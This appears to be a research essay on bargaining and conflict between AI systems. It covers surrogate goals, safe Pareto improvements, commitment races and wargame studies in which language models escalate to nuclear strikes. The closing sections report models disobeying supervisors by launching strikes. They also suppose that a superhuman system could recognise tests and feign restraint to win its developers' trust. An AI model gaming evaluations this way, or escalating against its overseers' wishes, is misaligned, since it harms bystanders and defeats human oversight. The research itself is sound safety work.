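Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a policy between always giving in and never giving in. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he suggested that an agent accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under a fair one. In his example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal leaves each with 8. The agent should refuse a deal that gives its rival 14 and itself 9, since accepting would reward the rival for holding out. But it can accept a deal that gives the rival 11 and itself 10, because the rival has gained nothing by rejecting the fair deal. Yudkowsky assumes that each side has some way of working out what is fair.

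He later got the same effect by having the system refuse some unfair demands at random. It accepts most of them but refuses just often enough that the rival would have done better to ask for its fair share.

Suppose a prize is worth 1 and each side's fair share is 0.5. The rival demands 0.8, and each side would lose 100 in a conflict. If the system refuses with probability *r*, the rival can expect 0.8(1 − *r*) − 100*r*. This equals the fair 0.5 when *r* = 0.3/100.8, or about 0.3 per cent, so if the system refuses slightly more often than that, the rival does worse than it would with its fair share. The system's expected loss from conflict is then about 0.3 per demand, on top of the 0.3 it gives up whenever it accepts.

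The refusal rate depends on what the *rival* would lose in a conflict. The harm to the system from refusing depends on what the system itself would lose, which is always 100 in the table.

| Rival's loss from conflict | Refusal rate that removes its gain | System's expected loss from conflict, per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7 |
| 0 | 37.5% | 37.5 |

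If each side lost a million in a conflict instead of 100, the expected loss would still be about 0.3, because the system could refuse far less often. A war that would ruin both sides therefore doesn't make a cautious system especially easy to exploit. The danger arises when the system has more to lose than its rival. For example, a system that protects a human population could be in the bottom row if its rival has hidden backups and no humans to protect.

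Refusing at random is worthwhile only if it deters enough demands. When both sides would lose 100 in a conflict, the system loses an average of about 0.6 per demand under this policy and 0.3 if it always concedes, so the policy breaks even if it prevents half of all demands. When the rival has nothing to lose, the policy has to prevent all but about one in 125.

Even in the favourable case, a 0.3 per cent risk of war per demand adds up to about 26 per cent over a hundred demands, and the system may not recover from even one war. The system also has to bind itself in advance to follow the dice, because once they come up "refuse" it would much rather take 0.2 than lose 100. Kavka's rational leader had the same difficulty with nuclear retaliation. A system that puts avoiding permanent loss ahead of everything else would concede instead of carrying out the refusal.

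Finally, the system has to know how much the rival would lose from conflict. Suppose the rival would lose 10 but convinces the system that the loss would be 100. The system then refuses 0.3 per cent of the time, and the rival's demand for 0.8 is still worth 0.77 to it on average. The rival therefore gains by exaggerating how much conflict would hurt it, whereas in most disputes a side gains by seeming not to mind a fight.

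### Making executed threats harmless

Refusal does so much harm in the bottom row because the rival then carries out its threat. A surrogate goal can remove that harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and works equally well on the agent. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

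Clifton suggests simulating clouds as a harmless threat to make against an AI system. A rival that would otherwise have threatened to create suffering digital minds could threaten to waste the same computing power on simulating clouds. In the bottom row of the table, the system would still refuse 37.5 per cent of demands, so extortion would be no more profitable than before, but the system's expected loss from executed threats would fall from 37.5 to roughly zero.

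The rival must prefer threatening the surrogate goal to threatening the original one. If both threats work equally well, it has no reason to choose the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the system slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. DiGiovanni would have the system give in to the surrogate threat as readily as to the original, but make the surrogate threat slightly easier to carry out.

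The rival also has to believe that the surrogate goal is real. If it suspects a ruse, it will threaten the system's original goal instead. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* notes that the system is then no worse off than it would be without a surrogate goal, since it still cares about its original goal and responds to the threat as it would have anyway.

A subtler problem is that once threats target a surrogate goal, refusing them no longer harms what the system's designers care about, so the designers would like it to refuse more often. A rival that expects this has good reason to keep threatening the original goal. DiGiovanni therefore thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if the system adopts them before it makes any other commitments about bargaining. The system would then already care about the surrogate goal when it chose its demands, and would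 not want to provoke threats against it.

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the goal to the model worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better, as did a procedure that split the task into three prompts. The first had the model detect a threat to burn money, the second had it rewrite that threat as the ordinary one, and the third, which didn't mention surrogate goals, had it respond. This procedure had the fewest side effects. When money was about to burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by an estimated 1 to 5 percentage points. Explaining the goal changed them by more than 10 if the model couldn't reason first.

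The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now very old. In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to instruct them not to. Nobody in the experiment played the threatener, so it didn't test whether a rival would accept the substitute.

### Limiting the damage when both sides fight

Surrogate goals don't help against a rival that attacks to seize data centres, because it isn't inflicting the damage as a punishment. But they belong to a broader class of arrangements, named safe Pareto improvements by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in 2022, that may help. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the two sides would otherwise have bargained, so they don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won. Honouring the result of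 a simulated war is one example.

DiGiovanni describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share for its own values no matter what. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Under a safe Pareto improvement, both make the same demands and still refuse to compromise, but they have agreed beforehand that they will then fight for control without doomsday devices. This removes the permanent destruction, but one side could still win permanently, so the agreement is less reassuring to the side that expects to lose.

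Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments. In their version of Chicken, each side gets −9 if both dare and crash, and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. The rules also allow an outright concession that gives 8 to the side that dares and nothing to the side that concedes, so nobody would normally make it. The two sides agree to play with tokens. Each writes down "dare" or "swerve", and both are bound to the result the agreement sets for that pair of tokens. If only one writes "dare", for example, the other makes the concession and receives 3 of the 8 in return, so they end up with 5 and 3. Each payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so each side gets −2 if both write "dare" and 4 if both write "swerve".

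The new payoffs keep the same proportions, so nobody has a reason to bargain differently. Nobody ends up worse off either. However, the outcome must still be bad when both sides play the "dare" token. In this example, they then draw lots, with a five-in-twelve chance of an actual crash.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, the two sides can avoid the real crash by bringing in an outsider. They promise that if both tokens read "dare", they will settle peacefully and pay the outsider as much as they would have lost in the crash. They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the proceeds. In a version where a crash leaves the two sides 24 points worse off in total and happens once in 36 games, an outsider should pay up to two thirds of a point for that right. The scheme assumes that the players can always make the payment. If each side would lose a hundred times the prize in a war,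 or be destroyed, they may not own enough to do so. The scheme is therefore least useful for the most destructive wars, which matter most here.

When several improvements are available, the two sides also have to choose one, and each may hold out for the one that favours it. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made improvements available much more often but tended to make choosing among them harder.

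DiGiovanni has since looked more closely at a worry about the renegotiating programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed. If both sides know that a clash will do little damage, each may demand more, just as people with insurance may take less care. A system could reassure its rival by showing that its demands are the same whether or not the rival takes part in the scheme.

That is hard to show, because the rival has to verify what the system would have done in a situation that never arose. The two might manage this by inspecting each other's code, but early AI systems may not be capable of it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rest on promises the other side can check afterwards, which requires less transparency. But a broken promise not to use a doomsday device would come to light too late.

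### Concessions that do not feed the next demand

A system may still want to concede something when none of these devices is available. It can limit the risk by conceding in small steps and continuing only if the rival reciprocates, as the psychologist Charles Osgood recommended to the United States in 1962. If the system divides a concession of 20 into twenty equal steps and stops as soon as the rival fails to match one, it loses at most 1 if the rival cheats. It should also prefer concessions it can take back and avoid those that would weaken it in the next dispute.

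Two cases from British foreign policy suggest that the last condition matters most. In the 1890s Britain began to give way to the United States in the Americas. Under American pressure, it accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border, and in 1901 it gave up its claim to share control of a future canal across Central America. In 1903 the British member of a tribunal on Alaska's border sided with the Americans against Canada. The demands didn't spread to Britain's vital interests, the Royal Navy could bring ships home, and in 1917 the United States entered a world war on Britain's side.

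At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Hitler had said it was his last territorial demand in Europe. The region contained most of the fortifications that protected the Czechs, and in March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands without a fight. Germany gained a large stock of weapons and the Škoda arms works. Defenders of the agreement say it gave Britain time to build fighters and radar stations, but Germany was also arming during that time.

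Britain's concessions to the United States were permanent and brought little in return at the time, yet they worked. Britain lost influence in a region it could no longer easily defend, but could still protect itself. The concession at Munich removed Czechoslovakia's defences and armed Germany. The United States and Germany also wanted very different things, though the British government could not be sure of either country's aims. Handing over computing power looks more like Munich, while a promise not to deploy in some region might resemble Britain's concessions to the United States.

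### Convincing a rival that you are not a threat

Accommodation can also mean showing a rival that it has nothing to fear. Verbal assurances aren't enough, because an aggressive power would offer the same ones. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can reassure others by making sacrifices that an aggressor would be unwilling to make. Suppose an aggressive system would gain 20 units by winning its rival's trust and then attacking, while a peaceful one would gain 30 from lasting trust. Giving up 25 units would be convincing because only the peaceful system would gain more than it gave up.

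Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many medium-range missiles as the United States did, and a year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut the army by 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade western Europe would have needed those forces. Gorbachev could take these risks because he kept a nuclear arsenal that would still have deterred an attack if he had misjudged the Americans. But the Soviet Union lost its allies in 1989 and broke up in 1991, so the case is better evidence that reassurance can work than that it is safe for the side offering it.

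When permanent victory is possible, this kind of signal requires a much larger sacrifice. If the aggressive system expects to gain 1,000 by waiting until it can win for good, the gesture has to mean giving up more than 1,000, and a peaceful system won't give up that much for trust worth 30. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the power shift problem. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They add that intentions may change once overwhelming power is within reach, so even an honest signal about today's government is weak evidence of what a later one would do.

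They see more promise in what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that make attacking difficult or impossible even for a side that could win. A peaceful state loses little by taking such a step because it never meant to attack, but an aggressor gives up everything it hoped to gain. For example, two AI systems might put the chips needed for an attack under joint control. The difficulty is finding a step that a side can't undo once it has pulled ahead.

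Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may doubt that AI can deliver a decisive advantage at all, or that the United States will get there first. In the earlier model of preventive war, a side attacked only if it put the chance of being overtaken above about 16 per cent, so lowering its estimate from 20 to 10 per cent would be enough to stop it from attacking. Some object that the United States shouldn't make concessions to adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint is in its own interest, because a preventive war would be very damaging even if the United States won.

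### What designers can settle in advance

Designers could build many of these policies into a system before any dispute begins, but deciding early has a danger that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel first forces the other to swerve. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other does, and may do so while it still understands little about its rival or the consequences. The drivers crash if both throw away their steering wheels before seeing what the other has done.

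Random refusal offers some protection because it removes the advantage of committing first. The system treats a demand for 0.8 the same whether or not the rival has already committed to it. But this deters only a rival that knows about the policy. In a race, the rival may have committed earlier, based on a wrong guess about how the system would respond. Even then, if both sides would lose 100 in a war, random refusal leads to war only about 0.3 per cent of the time, whereas a system that never gives in would fight every time.

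Clifton suggests that designers prepare instructions for an AI system's overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage. Systems could also make layered commitments, so that if their first demands are incompatible, they bargain a second time before anyone attacks. The second round can also fail, but only if the systems have again committed to incompatible demands.

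DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, and worries mainly that someone will accidentally rule them out first. A developer might reasonably forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, and any later threats against it would target what it actually cared about. DiGiovanni would allow an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available to consult.

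Designers can also decide which assets a system may never concede, such as its backups and the weapons it needs to retaliate. A limit on total concessions would stop a rival from taking everything through a series of small demands, though a rival that knew the limit could demand that much. If two developers build in different ideas of a fair share, each system will see the other's honest offers as attempts at exploitation and will sometimes refuse them. The developers could remove that source of war by agreeing on a standard of fairness before either system can fight.

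## Do today's AI systems hold back when escalation cannot be undone?

Designers who want an AI system to make concessions in a crisis need to know whether it would. Nobody can observe a dispute between two superhuman systems, but researchers have put language models in charge of simulated crises. The models often escalated and, in the longest games, never conceded anything. These results seem to count against accommodation, but none of the main experiments compared a war with reversible losses to an otherwise identical war with irreversible ones.

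Most later studies build on Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2024), noted that few earlier wargames had looked specifically at language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for different countries and could negotiate trade deals, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but peaceful moves were more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. Researchers have since tested much newer models in longer games, with many more repetitions.

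### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced their intended move and then secretly chose their actual move, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 ranged from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

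In 95 per cent of games, at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or a higher option. This may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher options were threats against cities, not attacks. All-out nuclear war happened three times. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage in its headline, but for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which is a milder measure.

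Opponents de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike, and only 18 per cent of the time after moves at the level of an actual strike. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputation. The game's rules are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side with the more aggressive move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, so conceding meant losing territory. A side that got far enough ahead won. Fighting wore down both armies, but territory decided the winner, and one side's gain in territory was the other's loss. No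 settlement was better for both sides than fighting on, so the bargaining range was empty. A person trying to win this game would also have had little reason to concede.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario included a warning that backing down would make allies defect, and another included a warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in games without a deadline, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Payne argues that its opponents learned they could safely pressure it, as the deterrence model would predict, and their written reasoning supports him. But its restraint would have hurt it under the scoring rule even if its opponents hadn't noticed.

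### When defeat is final

Twelve of Payne's games had a deadline, when whoever held more territory won. This was the closest the experiment came to varying whether losses were permanent, because a side that was behind at the deadline had no later turn to recover. GPT-5.2 went as far as a nuclear strike in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Claude escalated about equally far with and without a deadline.

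GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the earlier argument that a lasting result makes fighting more attractive, and it resembles what students did when the winner of a fight kept the prize. The difference is too large to plausibly be luck, even with so few games. But the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it planned to overthrow the government. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the story.

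The models mostly avoided all-out nuclear war, the one move that looks truly irreversible. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once. The other two all-out wars were accidental. Both times, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser move, which then escalated under a rule that gave every nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more aggressive. The models may have held back because the destruction would be permanent, or out of ordinary caution, since the game ended in mutual destruction if both sides chose all-out war together.

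Accidents therefore caused two of the three worst outcomes. That fits the earlier model of Chicken but isn't independent support for it, because Payne set the accident rate himself. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that Payne included them in his totals for the models' actions.

### A victory with no risk

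Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the danger of retaliation. Nine models each advised a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over resources. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would destroy its rival and win the game. Touchent varied whether Alpha was losing, level or already certain to win, and ran each version 30 times.

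In English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha would have won anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing and never otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 97 per cent of runs when Alpha was losing, 93 per cent when it was level and 40 per cent when it was winning. Some models therefore treated annihilation as a last resort, while others also used it to make an expected victory certain.

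Irrelevant details mattered as much as the stakes. When Touchent gave Sonnet the winning scenario in Japanese, it never launched. When he kept the prompt in English and added an instruction to write all analysis in English, which the model would presumably have done anyway, its launch rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. The prompt also didn't mention civilians and told the model that its leaders expected it to win. The permanent loss fell entirely on people the model hadn't been asked to care about, like the bystanders in a war between two AI systems.

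### Raising the stakes with a sentence

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models on single decisions instead of games. They gave the models 76 crises written by experts in international relations. For each crisis, the models recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. All eight chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of their answers, but they chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

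Some prompts added that the survival of the model's country was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. With these additions, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 points for the Chinese model GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

This comes close to testing the fear of permanent defeat, but not the fear of permanent destruction, because the added text made losing the dispute worse without making war worse. The added text also mentioned a nuclear strike every time, so the three models may have been following that suggestion.

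Jensen and colleagues also found some evidence that models will accommodate a rival when the options allow it. In a separate set of questions about arms control, the models could normally only cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. In Payne's game, a model could offer a concession but couldn't make it depend on what the other side did.

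### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 went as far as a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: single decision in a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: strike with no possible retaliation, in English | 100% of runs |

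Part of the gap arises because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games with deadlines lasted about 11 turns on average, and a model that chose a nuclear strike on 2 per cent of turns would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of games that long. The rest must come from differences in the rules, the story and the instructions, so someone could make GPT-5.2 look peaceful or ruthless by choosing which experiment to cite.

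The models may also treat a crisis as fiction. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore measure how the models play a game, and their refusals may be a better guide to what they would do if they thought the weapons were real. A model that recognises a test could behave more aggressively because it thinks nobody will get hurt, or more cautiously because it expects someone to grade it.

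A model can answer the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers agreed for just 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent some answers were nuclear and others weren't. The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time on average) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). That gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, but it shows how much a result can depend on details unrelated to whether escalation can be undone.

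It is also hard to say how people would have done, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave the same task to human players. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

*When the world's at stake*, in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, describes Payne's study as more careful than most of the headlines about it. It says it is sweeping to conclude that AI will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation if armed forces adopt it. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), a blog post, takes up an objection by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis is not the same as the value of a wargame. The post argues that wargames are useful because they reveal how people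 think under pressure. That is a good reason not to replace human players with models, but it matters less here, because the question is how AI systems would behave.

### What a direct test would change

A direct test would give models four versions of the same crisis. In two of them, both sides could rebuild within twenty years whatever a war destroyed, and in the other two nobody ever could. Within each pair, the experimenter should vary whether the loser could regain its power, to separate the effect of permanent destruction from that of permanent victory. Every version would need a settlement that both sides prefer to war, and concessions that could actually secure it.

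Permanent losses also tend to be larger in total, so a model might avoid them only because of their size. The experimenter could control for this by making the totals equal. At a discount factor of 0.95, losing 100 this year is as bad as losing 5 this year and every year after. A model that conceded more to avoid the permanent loss would be responding to its permanence.

The test would need far more than 21 games. Suppose models made concessions in 20 per cent of games when losses were recoverable and 30 per cent when they were permanent. An experimenter would need about 290 games of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the test with companies or software agents in place of countries would also be worthwhile, since a result that appeared only in Cold War stories might come from what the models had read about the Cold War.

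### A false report about a Chinese ship

In at least one case outside the laboratory, AI may have brought two nuclear powers closer to a clash. CNN reported it in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). In the spring, during the war with Iran, American commanders received intelligence that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026), which notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

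*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, relays more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intelligence about the ship's cargo, then used AI to write the report. Military aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources said the false intelligence "almost started a war", though nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

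In this case, AI contributed to a human misperception, and there was no conflict between AI systems. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that people were directly supervising the chatbot. The case counts against Kreps's hope that AI will reduce misreadings between governments. It also shows why fear of war may not be enough to prevent one. Officials who dreaded a war with China could still have ordered the boarding because they thought the ship was carrying something even more dangerous.

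### From present models to superhuman systems

These experiments show that training an AI system to be helpful and harmless is not enough to make it avoid nuclear escalation in every setting. We can't use them to estimate how often a superhuman system would escalate, because newer models have already replaced the ones tested, and a superhuman system could differ from the tested models much more than those newer models do.

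Greater intelligence might help a superhuman system find a settlement, but it might not make the system more cautious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes simulations in which better reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices and models disobeyed their supervisors by launching nuclear strikes. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. If a superhuman system followed its incentives more closely than present models do, those incentives would be a better guide to its behavior than how earlier models had acted in games.

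Present models also have nothing of their own to lose in these imaginary crises, whereas a superhuman system acting for itself might lose data centres in a real war. Payne's players had none of the bargaining tools that superhuman systems might use, such as reading each other's code, so his games could make those systems look more warlike than they would be.

Testing the superhuman system itself would avoid some of these problems, but the system might be able to tell a simulation from a real crisis. It would then lose nothing by holding back in the simulation, and an aggressive system trying to gain its developers' trust would do so.
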